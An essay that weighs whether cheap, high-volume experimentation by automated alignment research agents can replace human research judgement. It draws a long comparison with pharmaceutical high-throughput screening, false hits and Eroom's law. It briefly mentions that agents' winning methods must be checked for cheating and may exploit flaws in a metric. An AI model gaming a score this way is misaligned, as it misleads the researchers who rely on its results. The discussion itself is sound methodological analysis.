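# Can mass experimentation replace research judgement in automated alignment research?

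## The claim that volume can make up for judgement

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Much of it deals with particular failures. A language model may go along with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), assert under pressure something it otherwise treats as false (deception), or help with a harmful request because the request is framed as role-play (a jailbreak). Researchers develop training methods that make such failures rarer and tests that detect them.

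AI agents can now do part of this work by themselves. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes alignment ideas, runs the experiments and decides what to try next. In a study published in April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran nine of them side by side. Each agent had its own workspace, a shared forum, a store for code and access to a remote server that scored every method it submitted. An agent would think of a way to train a model, write the code, run the training, look at the score, read the other agents' posts and repeat the process. In a follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour in model usage, compared with the $150 an hour that they paid human researchers.

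A common objection to AI research agents is that they lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the "sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of 'taste'". Agents that run many cheap experiments could "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached, or succeed in directions that such a researcher would have abandoned. Anthropic based this suggestion on one alignment problem, on which nine agents outscored two human researchers, although one of the agents' best methods brought no significant gain on a production model. Anthropic also said it had deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success.

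The claim implies that if ideas become easy to produce, the scarce skill is evaluation, which means setting experiments up well enough that people can trust the results. An evaluator can examine the research itself or the process that produced it, and most real evaluations combine the two, according to the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Anthropic wants people to inspect both.

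A month earlier, David Africa (2026) had argued nearly the reverse in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*. Africa also expects AI to take over running experiments soon, but thinks the hard part of research is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter, and that execution was never the main bottleneck. When execution becomes easy, a researcher who is good at the hard part can direct far more experiments and so becomes more valuable. Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity and invest in people with good taste. In economic terms, Africa treats plentiful experiments as a complement to judgement, whereas Anthropic treats them as a substitute for it.

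### Taste and brute force

Anthropic describes taste as an intuitive sense of which ideas might work and which won't. *Research Taste*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Under both definitions, taste is the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured part of this ability by asking AI models which of two research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers less often than the researchers agreed with one another, which gives some support to the premise that agents have weak taste.

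Brute-force experimentation does without the foresight. It means testing very many candidates and keeping the best scorers, instead of choosing a few in advance.

Whether volume can make up for judgement depends partly on how "taste" is defined. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the April experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest judging taste only by the final results of the directions it selects, not by qualities such as elegance. They point out that modelling the probability that each training label is correct sounds elegant but may do worse than simple self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. If taste is judged only by results, they think it debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity".

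Taste then matters only as a success rate, and trying more ideas can make up for a lower rate. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, compared with one in fifty of an agent's. If the researcher tries five ideas, the chance that at least one works is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The agent needs to try about 55 ideas for the same chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁵), but at a few dollars an hour the agent may well be cheaper.

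The calculation assumes that the 55 ideas are independent attempts and that someone can recognise a success. Agents left to themselves tend to repeat one another, which is why Anthropic gave each one a different starting direction. Recognising a success matters because one good method among 55 is of little use if the test ranks a bad one first.

### Choosing the problem, the measure and the idea

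People arguing about research taste often conflate three decisions: which problem to work on, what to count as success, and which idea to try next. Running more experiments affects each decision differently.

Brute force is most likely to work for choosing which ideas to try, because the problem and the score are already set, an experiment takes minutes or hours, and little is lost if a guess is wrong. The agents in the April experiment chose little besides which ideas to try. People had already chosen the problem, which was training a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher, as well as the models, the datasets and the score. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that a training method closes.

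Choosing a measure is harder to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they count measurement among these. Researchers can't put an advanced and possibly misaligned model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much evidence a good result on a proxy provides about the model that worries them.

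Running more experiments doesn't help with that judgement, and it can make a bad one more harmful. A flaw in a metric affects all research that optimises for that metric. Bowkis and colleagues add that a larger volume of research contains more errors in total, and that reviewers under pressure to get through it will probably catch fewer of them.

The problem itself often has no score. Steering a body of research means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. Baig and colleagues note that some proposals are much more important or tractable than others, and that a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time. Cheap agents can waste a week on the wrong question too. Chen and colleagues also point out that their own approach doesn't cover new or rare failures, because these have no benchmarks for the agents to optimise.

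Africa sorts research tasks by how soon AI will automate them. The sorting rests on how cheaply someone can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task draws on. Four categories come out:

- **A, specified technical execution:** running a set of benchmarks on a new model, or implementing a method from its description. In March 2026 Africa expected near-full automation of most such alignment work within 6 to 12 months.
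- **B, open-ended technical work within a domain:** designing a new test for a particular capability, or extending a known technique to a new setting.
- **C, formalisation:** defining "deceptive alignment", for instance, precisely enough that someone could write a test for it and be confident that it tests the right thing.
- **D, conceptual and strategic judgement:** setting research agendas and deciding what the field should work on.

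Choosing an idea mostly falls under B, choosing a measure under C and choosing a problem under D. Divided this way, the two positions conflict less than they first seem to. Anthropic's claim about volume is about B, and Africa partly concedes it by relaying the view that brute force partly substitutes for human intuition in exploratory machine learning. Africa's claim about rising returns to judgement is mainly about C and D, and Anthropic's corollary, that evaluation becomes the bottleneck, is close to the same claim about C.

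Chen and colleagues arrive at a similar division of labour, in which a person chooses or builds the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods at a scale people cannot match, and people refine what the agents find. They go further than Africa on the search step, because they interpret their results as suggesting that current agents may not need experienced researchers to tell them where to start.

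Researchers still disagree about how long C and D will stay with people. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to the weak-teacher problem would let developers train agents on work that has no objective score. Africa expected AI to be a useful sparring partner in formalisation, worth perhaps a factor of two, but expected no step change within 18 months. Africa holds this view loosely, though, and allows that taste might be a product of reasoning and search, in which case what feels to a person like an intuitive leap may be "actually quite searchable".

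### Drug screening as a precedent

Drug companies made a similar bet decades earlier with high-throughput screening (HTS), the automated testing of a large chemical library against a biological target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) says HTS "assumes no prior knowledge" of the type of molecule likely to work, and contrasts it with focused screening, where chemists use what they know about the target to pick a smaller set of molecules. At Pfizer, according to *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (2007), the process grew from 800 compounds a week to 7,200 by 1989, and by 1992 it supplied the starting material for about 40% of the company's discovery projects. The comparison with AARs is fair because both processes test many candidates instead of selecting a few in advance, and both rank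 candidates by a quick automatic score that stands in for a slow and expensive outcome. Decades later, people in drug discovery still disagree about how well HTS worked. *HTS and hit finding in academia* describes a "chequered history" of heavy investment without the expected stream of new drugs, while *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research* (2011) dismisses claims that screening lowered the industry's productivity and stifled its creativity as myths.

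| Stage | Drug screening | Automated alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Library: stored compounds, sometimes several million | Pool of ideas: training methods that agents propose and code |
| Score | Assay: a laboratory test of, say, how strongly a compound blocks an enzyme | Metric: PGR, or a score on safety benchmarks |
| Winner | Hit: a compound whose score passes the threshold for further study | Top-scoring method |
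| Check on the winner | Counter-screen: a different kind of test, meant to expose hits that only fooled the first | Held-out test: data or a benchmark that the agents never see |
| Outcome that matters | Clinical trial: whether the drug is safe and works in patients | Use on a frontier model: whether the model behaves as intended |

The comparison with drug screening is inexact in two ways. A chemical library exists before the screen begins, whereas agents devise candidates as they go, with earlier results in view. An AAR therefore has the advantage of exercising some judgement and searching less blindly than a screening robot. The other difference, in the bottom row, is a disadvantage for AARs. A clinical trial is a controlled test on a limited number of patients, and a drug that fails there normally goes no further. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no equally safe final test,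 because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone notices the mistake.

### What "replace" would have to mean

Volume replaces judgement if a search through many unselected ideas does at least as well on the outcome that matters as an equally expensive search steered by researchers. Dropping any of these conditions would make the comparison easier.

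A cost comparison has to include everything the agents need. At the prices that Chen and colleagues report, a researcher's hourly pay of $150 buys about 37 hours of an agent, but that leaves out the graphics processors on which the agents train their models. In the April experiment, agents cost $22 per hour with training included, so $150 buys about seven hours (though a researcher who runs experiments needs processors too). The agents also take up people's time. Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered, and someone has to read the winning methods and look for cheating. This may not add much, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them.

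A high score cannot settle whether volume makes up for judgement, because the best of many noisy scores rises with the number of tries even when all the methods are equally good. Brute force will therefore tend to look strong on whatever metric it selects by. Drug research gives a reason to take the difference between scores and outcomes seriously. In *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, who studies the industry's productivity, describes a "brute-force bias", a habit of overestimating how much large-scale screening and molecular biology raise the odds that a molecule proves safe and effective in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) notes that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge technical gains. For alignment, the corresponding outcome is how a frontier model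 behaves in use. Held-out benchmarks and tests on larger models are closer to that outcome than the agents' own score is, and they are usually the best evidence available.

For the comparison to be fair, the researchers must also be able to test and revise their ideas on the same budget as the agents. If both sides are given the same problem and metric and the agents do better, that shows volume can replace judgement about which ideas to try. To show that it can also replace judgement about which problem or metric to choose, the agents would have to make those choices too, and their results would have to be judged by a standard they had no part in setting.

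## How drug screening works and why most first hits are false

### From chance finds to screening robots

Before automation, drug companies found leads, the compounds from which chemists develop a drug, partly by luck and partly by reasoning. In the 1950s and 1960s they tested known compounds, or whatever molecules they had at hand, mostly in live animals. *Continuing evolution of the drug discovery process in the pharmaceutical industry* (Ratti and Trist, 2001) credits this approach with the antipsychotic chlorpromazine and the first benzodiazepine tranquillisers, but reports that companies had too few molecules, with too little variety in their structures. A compound that acted on its target could also fail in an animal that absorbed it poorly or broke it down quickly, so a failed test didn't show whether the compound acted on its target. When a compound did work, researchers often didn't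 know how, so they struggled to design a replacement if it later proved toxic.

Companies then moved to a more deliberate method. Chemists started from a hormone or neurotransmitter that the body makes and altered the molecule until it blocked its receptor instead of activating it. James Black's team developed the ulcer drug cimetidine this way. They first observed that a modified form of histamine set off responses that an ordinary antihistamine could not block, which suggested a second type of histamine receptor. They then found another modified form that activated this receptor only weakly. Swapping one chemical group and lengthening the side chain removed the activation and made the molecule bind more tightly. The result was burimamide, the first selective blocker of the receptor. Further changes produced cimetidine, which was more potent and worked by mouth.

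At every step of such a project, someone had to know which change to try next. The method worked less well for receptors that respond to peptides or proteins, because chemists found it harder to tell which features of these large molecules mattered.

Start-ups such as Agouron and Vertex attracted investors with the idea that computers could reveal a target's structure and let scientists build a molecule to fit. For a time, people expected this kind of reasoning to replace random screening, according to Scrip, a trade publication. Screening spread instead, and a 2005 article in GEN, a biotechnology magazine, included the claim that HTS had also replaced the structure–activity approach at a large majority of companies. In that approach, chemists vary a molecule and watch how its effect changes, as Black's team had done.

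At Pfizer the change began in 1986 with the screening of natural products. According to *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening*, the company replaced fermentation broths with synthetic compounds dissolved in a common laboratory solvent, and tested them in 96-well plates. The switch to solutions made a large practical difference because companies had until then kept compounds as dry powders in vials, and staff weighed and diluted each one by hand. *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery* (Tomé, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) puts the capacity of that process at about 20,000 compounds a year. Glaxo Wellcome's US site introduced its high-throughput programme in mid-1996. Within about a year its compound department had supplied more than 365,000 liquid samples, as the company reported in *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*, from a 1997 symposium on laboratory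 automation.

Two other advances supplied the robots with material for screening. Molecular biologists learned to produce human receptors and enzymes in the laboratory, so companies no longer had to rely on animal tissue. Combinatorial chemistry, which joins a small set of building blocks in very many combinations, supplied more compounds to test. Chemists at British Biotech explained in 1996 that they needed automated synthesis because making compounds one by one could no longer keep up with the assays.

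Their talk appears in *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR* (1997), a record of the previous year's symposium. In the same volume, Walter Moos of the biotechnology company Chiron described efforts to make drug discovery better, faster and cheaper, and credited automation with much of a "new wave of unprecedented productivity". The largest ambition of the period was to test every plausible compound against every human target. *Patient-derived stem cells*, a review of drug discovery for brain diseases, estimates that this would take up to 10¹² assays.

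*A review of high-throughput screening approaches for drug discovery* (Armstrong, 1999) reported rates above 20,000 compounds a week and discussed systems meant to test 100,000 a day. But many companies with automated screening found that their slowest step was now developing the assay and target, or the chemistry that followed screening. These steps often took longer than the two or three months needed to screen a whole library. This experience fits fairly well with Anthropic's prediction that evaluation becomes the scarce skill once ideas are easy to generate.

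### One campaign, step by step

In a small academic screen, Alves, Dechering and colleagues looked for compounds that push stem cells from human bone marrow towards becoming bone (*High-Throughput Assay for the Identification of Compounds Regulating Osteogenic Differentiation*, 2011). They worked in an ordinary research laboratory without expensive robots.

Their library held 1,280 compounds, whereas most large drug companies have between 0.5 and 4 million. It was also less random than a typical company collection, because every compound in it already had a known biological activity and many were marketed drugs.

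The assay measured alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that marks bone formation. The team put cells in each well, added one compound at one dose, waited four days and measured the light from a reaction that the enzyme drives. They divided the result by an estimate of the number of cells, so that a compound couldn't score well just by making the cells multiply. Companies also usually test at a single dose in the first pass, and cost is a major reason. Armstrong points out that at 500,000 compounds a week, even $1 per well would exceed most budgets.

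Each plate also had control wells. The positive controls were cells in a medium that triggers bone development, and the negative controls were cells in a basic medium without the trigger. The team used these wells to see what success and failure looked like on that plate.

The team then left out the top and bottom 10% of compounds on each plate, calculated the mean and standard deviation of the rest, and counted as a hit any compound more than three standard deviations above that mean. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because leaving out the extremes shrinks the standard deviation. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would be only about two ordinary standard deviations above the mean, and about 30 of the 1,280 compounds would exceed it by chance. The team screened cells from two donors and got 29 hits in one screen and 32 in the other, about as many as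 chance alone would produce.

The overlap between the two lists is much better evidence. We would expect less than one compound to appear on both by chance, but 14 did, and the team pursued only those. But a compound that interfered with the measurement would also have appeared on both lists, so the 14 still needed further tests.

Two of the 14 were unavailable. The team retested the other 12 at ten concentrations each, plotted the effect against the dose (a dose-response curve), and confirmed five. The curves also required some interpretation. Enzyme activity per cell was higher with about 3 micromolar of a compound called H-8 than with 1 micromolar, but the higher dose was toxic to the cells, so the team continued with the lower one.

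They then checked the five compounds with a different measurement, this time in cells from four donors. An antibody attached a fluorescent label to cells that carried the enzyme, and a machine counted the labelled cells one by one. Only H-8 worked in all four donors both with and without the bone-triggering medium. Another compound, propentofylline, worked in just one donor, where it raised the share of labelled cells from 44% to 69%. In a test of that donor alone, it would have looked like one of the two best compounds.

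Industrial campaigns follow much the same sequence, with a counter-screen to find compounds that act on the assay instead of the target, and a review by chemists before anyone spends serious money on a hit. Drug Target Review's *The importance of adequately triaging hits from HTS campaigns* says a good assay should confirm more than 70% of its hits on retesting. Many assays do worse. In *Novel scaffolds for inhibition of Cruzipain identified from high-throughput screening*, a search for compounds that block a parasite's enzyme, 15 compounds passed the first screen. On retesting at a similar dose, six gave consistent results, five no longer blocked the enzyme and four made it more active.

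### What the assay-quality score measures

Before relying on an assay, screeners usually calculate a quality score called Z′ ("Z-prime") from its controls:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations. Suppose the positive controls average 100 with a standard deviation of 6, and the negative controls average 10 with a standard deviation of 4. Z′ is then 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. Nearly all positive readings will be above 82 and nearly all negative ones below 22, leaving a gap of 60 units, which is two thirds of the distance between the averages. If both standard deviations doubled, Z′ would drop to 0.33. Alves and colleagues regard a score of 0.5 or more as excellent, and their plates scored between 0.6 and 0.7.

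Z′ measures how consistently an assay separates its controls. The formula uses no data from the test compounds, so a high score doesn't mean that the hits are real. The assay in *Burkholderia pseudomallei d‐alanine‐d‐alanine ligase*, a study of a possible antibiotic target, had a Z′ of 0.8. The researchers screened 6,775 compounds with it and retested 74 hits, of which 61 appeared to be false positives. This share is probably higher than usual, because they deliberately included some compounds known to cause problems in assays and at first ran the assay without detergent, which suppresses a common kind of false hit.

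The formula also has no term for the disease, so an assay can measure the wrong target precisely. The bone assay would have had the same Z′ even if alkaline phosphatase had no connection with bone. Andrade, Bento and colleagues (2016), in *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development*, write that screening against defined targets has produced many clinical candidates, but that several failed in later trials, mainly because the targets were invalid.

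Even with the right target, a screening score measures only some of the properties a drug needs. Ratti and Trist, who worked at Glaxo Wellcome, reported in 2001 that a candidate's chance of reaching the market was still around 10% despite the new technology. They attributed this to the technology's focus on potency and selectivity, when many molecules failed for other reasons. They cite an estimate that 41% of failures came from poor biopharmaceutical properties, such as poor absorption, and 22% from toxicity.

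In 1995 Pfizer began to extend its screening to properties such as stability and protein binding. In 1996 it tested 90 compounds a week for these properties, whereas its main screen had reached 7,200 a week by 1989. The tests closer to the final outcome were therefore about 80 times slower. An alignment benchmark can likewise give nearly identical scores on repeated runs and still be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use.

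### Why rare successes make most hits false

Even an assay that seldom makes mistakes will produce mostly false hits if real successes are rare enough. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected candidates that are truly good, depends on the proportion of good candidates in the library (p), the proportion of those that the assay catches (s), and the proportion of bad candidates that it wrongly flags (f):

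PPV = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

If 0.1% of a library of 1,000,000 compounds are truly active, it contains 1,000 active compounds. An assay that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest gives 800 true hits and 4,995 false ones, so only about one hit in seven is real. A counter-screen that passes 90% of the true hits and 10% of the false ones leaves 720 true hits and about 500 false ones, so about three in five are real. The improvement is smaller if the compounds that caused false hits in the assay also tend to pass the counter-screen.

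| Stage | True hits | False hits | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole library | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After the assay | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| After a counter-screen that passes 10% of false hits | 720 | about 500 | 59% |
| After a counter-screen that passes 80% of false hits | 720 | 3,996 | 15% |

The example's numbers are realistic. Ivanov (2026), in *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data*, suggests assuming that 1% or less of a commercially available set of molecules is active against any given protein, and more likely 0.1% or less. One screen found only 51 active compounds among 284,220, and Ivanov thinks screens that find none probably go unreported. The share of compounds flagged in the example, 0.58% of the library, is also plausible. Goodwin, Shahtahmassebi and Hanley (2020), in *Statistical models for identifying frequent hitters in high throughput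 screening*, examined 872 public screens with almost 224 million individual tests, of which 0.78% were active.

The PPV depends heavily on the base rate. If 1% of the library were active, the same assay would have a PPV of about 62%. At the rate in Ivanov's example, 0.018%, the PPV would be below 3%. Screening a larger library with the same base rate would not change the PPV. Ten million compounds would yield 8,000 true hits and 49,950 false ones, so the PPV would still be 14%, but there would be ten times as many hits to check. A larger search therefore helps only if the later tests can handle the extra hits.

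Whether repeating the assay helps depends on why the false hits occurred. If they were all independent accidents, such as a badly filled well, a second run would wrongly flag only 0.5% of the 4,995 false hits, or about 25. The number of true hits would fall to 640, and the PPV would rise to 96%. But if the false hits came from compounds that interfere with the assay, most of them would pass every repeat. Similarly, rerunning an alignment method with new random seeds exposes a lucky score, but it won't expose a method that exploits a flaw in the metric, and neither will a held-out benchmark with the same flaw.

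### Clumping, reactive and light-emitting compounds

Many false hits come from compounds that interfere with the assay. One common cause is aggregation. Some organic molecules clump together in water into tiny particles that block enzymes indiscriminately, so the compound looks like a drug for whatever enzyme the assay contains. A little detergent breaks up the clumps, so if the effect disappears when detergent is present, it probably came from aggregation.

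*A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) applied this test to 70,563 molecules from a library of the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers tested each molecule against β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin-like antibiotics, at seven or more concentrations. They found 1,274 inhibitors, of which 1,204, or 95%, were clearly sensitive to detergent. The remaining 70 made up about 0.1% of the library. The researchers also bought 31 of the molecules separately and examined them with slower methods, which confirmed the classification of 29.

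The 95% applies to one enzyme and to hits obtained without detergent, so it isn't an estimate for all screens. A laboratory that adds detergent from the start would avoid most of these hits. The study shows that a single artefact can account for nearly all the hits in a screen, and that a simple change to the test can expose it. Aggregators also tended to have unusually steep dose-response curves, but the connection was too loose to identify them reliably from the curve alone.

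Reactive compounds also cause false hits. A useful drug usually fits a particular site on its target, but a reactive compound may bond with many different proteins or with other ingredients of the assay. The resulting effect can be strong and repeatable, but chemists have little hope of making it selective.

Compounds can also produce false hits by interfering with light, because many assays report their result as a change in brightness. A compound that fluoresces adds light of its own, and a coloured compound may absorb some of the signal. In assays that use luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, a compound that blocks luciferase dims the light just as a compound that blocks the real target would.

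*Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors* tested for this weakness before its main screen. The goal was to block the proteasome, which recycles proteins, in the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The researchers first ran a set of known nuisance compounds through the assay and found that some could interfere with the luciferase. They then built a counter-screen to detect such compounds before screening 18,098 new ones. The counter-screen was useful because they had designed it around a specific way the first test could go wrong.

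Pfizer's Mark Noe recommends pairing an enzyme test with a physical measurement of whether the compound binds to the target. In Lab Manager's *A conversation with Pfizer Chemistry VP Mark Noe, PhD*, he says that activity in the enzyme test without binding strongly suggests an artefact. The pairing works well because a compound that interferes with one measurement often doesn't affect the other. Noe wants laboratories to run both at nearly the same time, so that scientists don't spend months on a compound before discovering that its activity is an artefact.

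Some artefacts get past the first screen and into the literature. *Evaluating Known Zika Virus NS2B-NS3 Protease Inhibitor Scaffolds*, a study of compounds related to published leads, traced their apparent effect to aggregation. It also describes other published series with the same problem, including compounds that had seemed to block a parasite enzyme at very low concentrations. These cases suggest that even strong or published hits need to be tested for aggregation with detergent.

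### Frequent hitters and PAINS filters

Some compounds turn up as hits in screen after screen, often against unrelated targets. Chemists call them frequent hitters and suspect that many of them interfere with assays. In 2010 Baell and Holloway introduced filters for pan-assay interference compounds (PAINS), which flag suspects by fragments of their chemical structure. The filters are attractive because a company can apply them to a million compounds on a computer and remove the suspects before testing anything.

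A compound with a suspicious fragment can still be useful. Capuzzi and colleagues objected in 2017 that the filters also discard good compounds, and Goodwin and colleagues note that problematic fragments occur in pharmaceutically useful compounds. Some compounds also hit frequently because they really do act on several proteins.

Goodwin and colleagues tested whether statistics could separate frequent hitters from normal compounds more clearly. An existing method assumes that every test of a compound has the same small chance of a hit. At the average rate of 0.78%, a compound tested 300 times should have two or three hits, so one with ten would look suspicious. The method labelled 42,264 compounds in the public data as frequent hitters. But it also found many compounds with suspiciously few hits, which suggested that the model was wrong. Hit rates in individual screens ranged from zero to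 almost 70%, so a single probability could not describe them all. A more flexible model left fewer outliers at both ends, and the researchers found no clear boundary between normal compounds and frequent hitters.

Someone therefore has to decide how many good compounds to lose in order to avoid wasting time on bad ones. It is probably better to use a filter to flag compounds for further testing than to reject them outright. The Zika study argues for this approach to aggregation. Computer models can predict aggregation with reasonable accuracy, but it depends on the concentration and the solution, and even successful drugs aggregate at high concentrations. A filter that rejected every compound capable of aggregating would reject some of those drugs.

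Screening was also less varied than its volume suggests. In the public data, about 219,000 compounds, an eighth of the total, accounted for 62% of tests, while about 235,000 were tested only once. Poor record-keeping added to the repetition. Laboratories tested GABA, a common neurotransmitter, 893 times in 872 screens because it appeared in their libraries more than once. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that repeatedly testing the same core libraries is unlikely to uncover fundamentally new classes of drug. AI agents that repeat one another's ideas are similarly unlikely to find fundamentally new ones.

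### Where chemists' judgement came back in

High-throughput screening meant chemists no longer had to guess which compound to test first, but they still had to make many decisions about the results. Drug Target Review's *A pragmatic approach to hit validation following biochemical high-throughput screening* draws on more than 40 campaigns against cancer targets at a small drug discovery organisation. The organisation's scientists look for false positives immediately after a screen, before doing further work on the hits. They fit the sequence of follow-up tests to each target and assay, which requires biologists and medicinal chemists to work closely together. A standard sequence would be easier to automate, but it would miss interference specific to a particular assay.

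Chemists also have to decide which surviving hits to spend more money on. *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* recommends setting a higher bar when resources are scarce, and sometimes a lower one when the target is especially valuable, novel or difficult. Assay scores don't include this information about resources and targets. The article calls for expert judgement at several stages between the compound library and the lead, although it acknowledges that experienced medicinal chemists disagree about what a good compound looks like.

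Judgement matters again once a hit has proved genuine, because few hits can become drugs unchanged. An early example is Merck's work on cholecystokinin, a signalling peptide in the gut and brain. The older method of modifying the body's own molecules had failed on peptide receptors. In 1985 Merck scientists screened products of microbial fermentation and found asperlicin, which blocked one type of cholecystokinin receptor. Defenders of screening value it for finds like this, and *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research* calls wider use of screening essential for discovering new chemical types.

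Asperlicin was only a starting point. Merck's chemists noticed that part of its structure resembled a benzodiazepine, the family that includes diazepam (Valium), with a large attachment derived from the amino acid tryptophan. They guessed that combining diazepam and tryptophan might imitate it, and made a series of such compounds. The best, devazepide, bound to the receptor at concentrations below one nanomolar, whereas asperlicin had needed micromolar concentrations. Devazepide also bound more than 1,000 times as strongly to that receptor as to the related type.

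## What screening delivered in the clinic

Devazepide never reached the market, and people who call high-throughput screening (HTS) a failure have in mind outcomes like this, in which screening produces promising molecules but few medicines. Amirkia and Heinrich (2015) surveyed 52 specialists in natural products for *Natural products and drug discovery*. One called HTS "an abject failure in terms of discovery", and another knew of screens in which more than a million synthetic compounds had yielded nothing. These specialists aren't neutral, since one blamed the arrival of HTS for management's decision to write off natural products. But the industry's falling output per dollar and the record of antibacterial screening are better evidence for calling HTS a failure.

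### Fewer drugs per dollar

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved in the US each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. The result halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, which adds up to the hundredfold rise in cost per drug. They called the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) because the industry's tools had improved enormously over the same period. *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) reports that screening a library against a protein became about ten times cheaper from the mid-1990s, and that DNA sequencing became 10¹⁰ times more efficient.

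Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes. Each new drug has to beat a growing stock of good, cheap older ones, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators have tolerated less risk since 1962, when the thalidomide disaster led the US to tighten its drug law. Companies also tended to respond to problems by adding money and staff. The last cause is the "brute-force bias", a tendency to expect too much of molecular biology and mass screening. In *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell still considers the four broadly correct for the years up to 2010, but he would no longer single out the regulator, because its caution probably reflects what society wants.

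The timing of the decline makes it weak evidence against screening. If output per dollar halved steadily every nine years, it would have fallen about 22-fold by 1990, when screening robots were only beginning to spread, and less than fivefold in the next 20 years. As early as 1980, *Nature* published an article on what was slowing drug innovation. Screening therefore didn't start the decline, but it didn't visibly slow it either, despite expectations that automation would bring "unprecedented productivity".

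The fall stopped around 2010. Scannell describes the trend since then as flat, though in his OECD essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, he says it may have risen slightly. Approvals used to run at 20 to 30 a year and have since roughly doubled, but more of the new drugs treat rare diseases, which affect fewer patients. He gives much of the credit to genetics, which lets researchers identify patients who share a single faulty mechanism and build good laboratory models of it.

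### Seventy screens and five leads

Antibacterial research is a more direct test of screening, because several companies reported how many screens they ran as well as what they found. Their campaigns began with the first complete bacterial genome, published in 1995, which let researchers search for proteins that bacteria need and humans lack. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) returned to the field with this strategy. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) reports that GSK evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns in seven years.

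According to *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*, GSK showed that 160 of the genes were essential to the bacteria and screened 70 of the corresponding targets against its compound collection. Only 16 screens gave hits, and only five produced lead compounds. Karen Shaw of Cubist Pharmaceuticals told a workshop that chemists optimised two of the five and that neither reached human trials (National Research Council, *Challenges in Screening*, 2014).

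GSK's 70 screens produced five leads, a success rate of 7%. Vallance (2014), then GSK's head of pharmaceutical research, compared this with an industry average of 80% across all types of disease. Tomé and colleagues cite a lower success rate for high-throughput screening in general, about 50%, but GSK's result is far below that too.

| Organisation | What it screened | Type of assay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
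| GSK, 1995–2001 | 70 campaigns | Mainly isolated enzymes | 16 campaigns with hits, 5 leads |
| Pfizer | 62 campaigns | Enzymes and whole bacteria | 4 leads |
| AstraZeneca, 2001–2010 | 65 campaigns | Isolated targets and whole bacteria | Few compounds with useful activity in cells |
| GARDP, published 2024 | 48,015 compounds | Live drug-resistant bacteria | 2 confirmed hits, no leads |

*Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance* gives the number and dates of AstraZeneca's campaigns. In *ESKAPEing the labyrinth of antibacterial discovery* (2015), company scientists Tommasi, Brown and colleagues attribute the poor results to an incomplete understanding of how compounds get through bacterial membranes and how bacteria pump them out again. The problem is worst in Gram-negative bacteria, which have two membranes. An isolated enzyme in a test well has no membrane around it, so a compound can work perfectly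 against it there but never reach the same enzyme inside a bacterium.

Shaw described a related problem. Activity against an enzyme and activity against bacteria often varied independently, and a compound that killed bacteria was often just toxic. Chemists could spend months making a compound better at killing bacteria without improving its effect on the intended target. In a 2007 talk subtitled *It's not about the target*, David Pompliano, who had worked on the GSK paper, reported extremely limited success in finding suitable leads for any new target.

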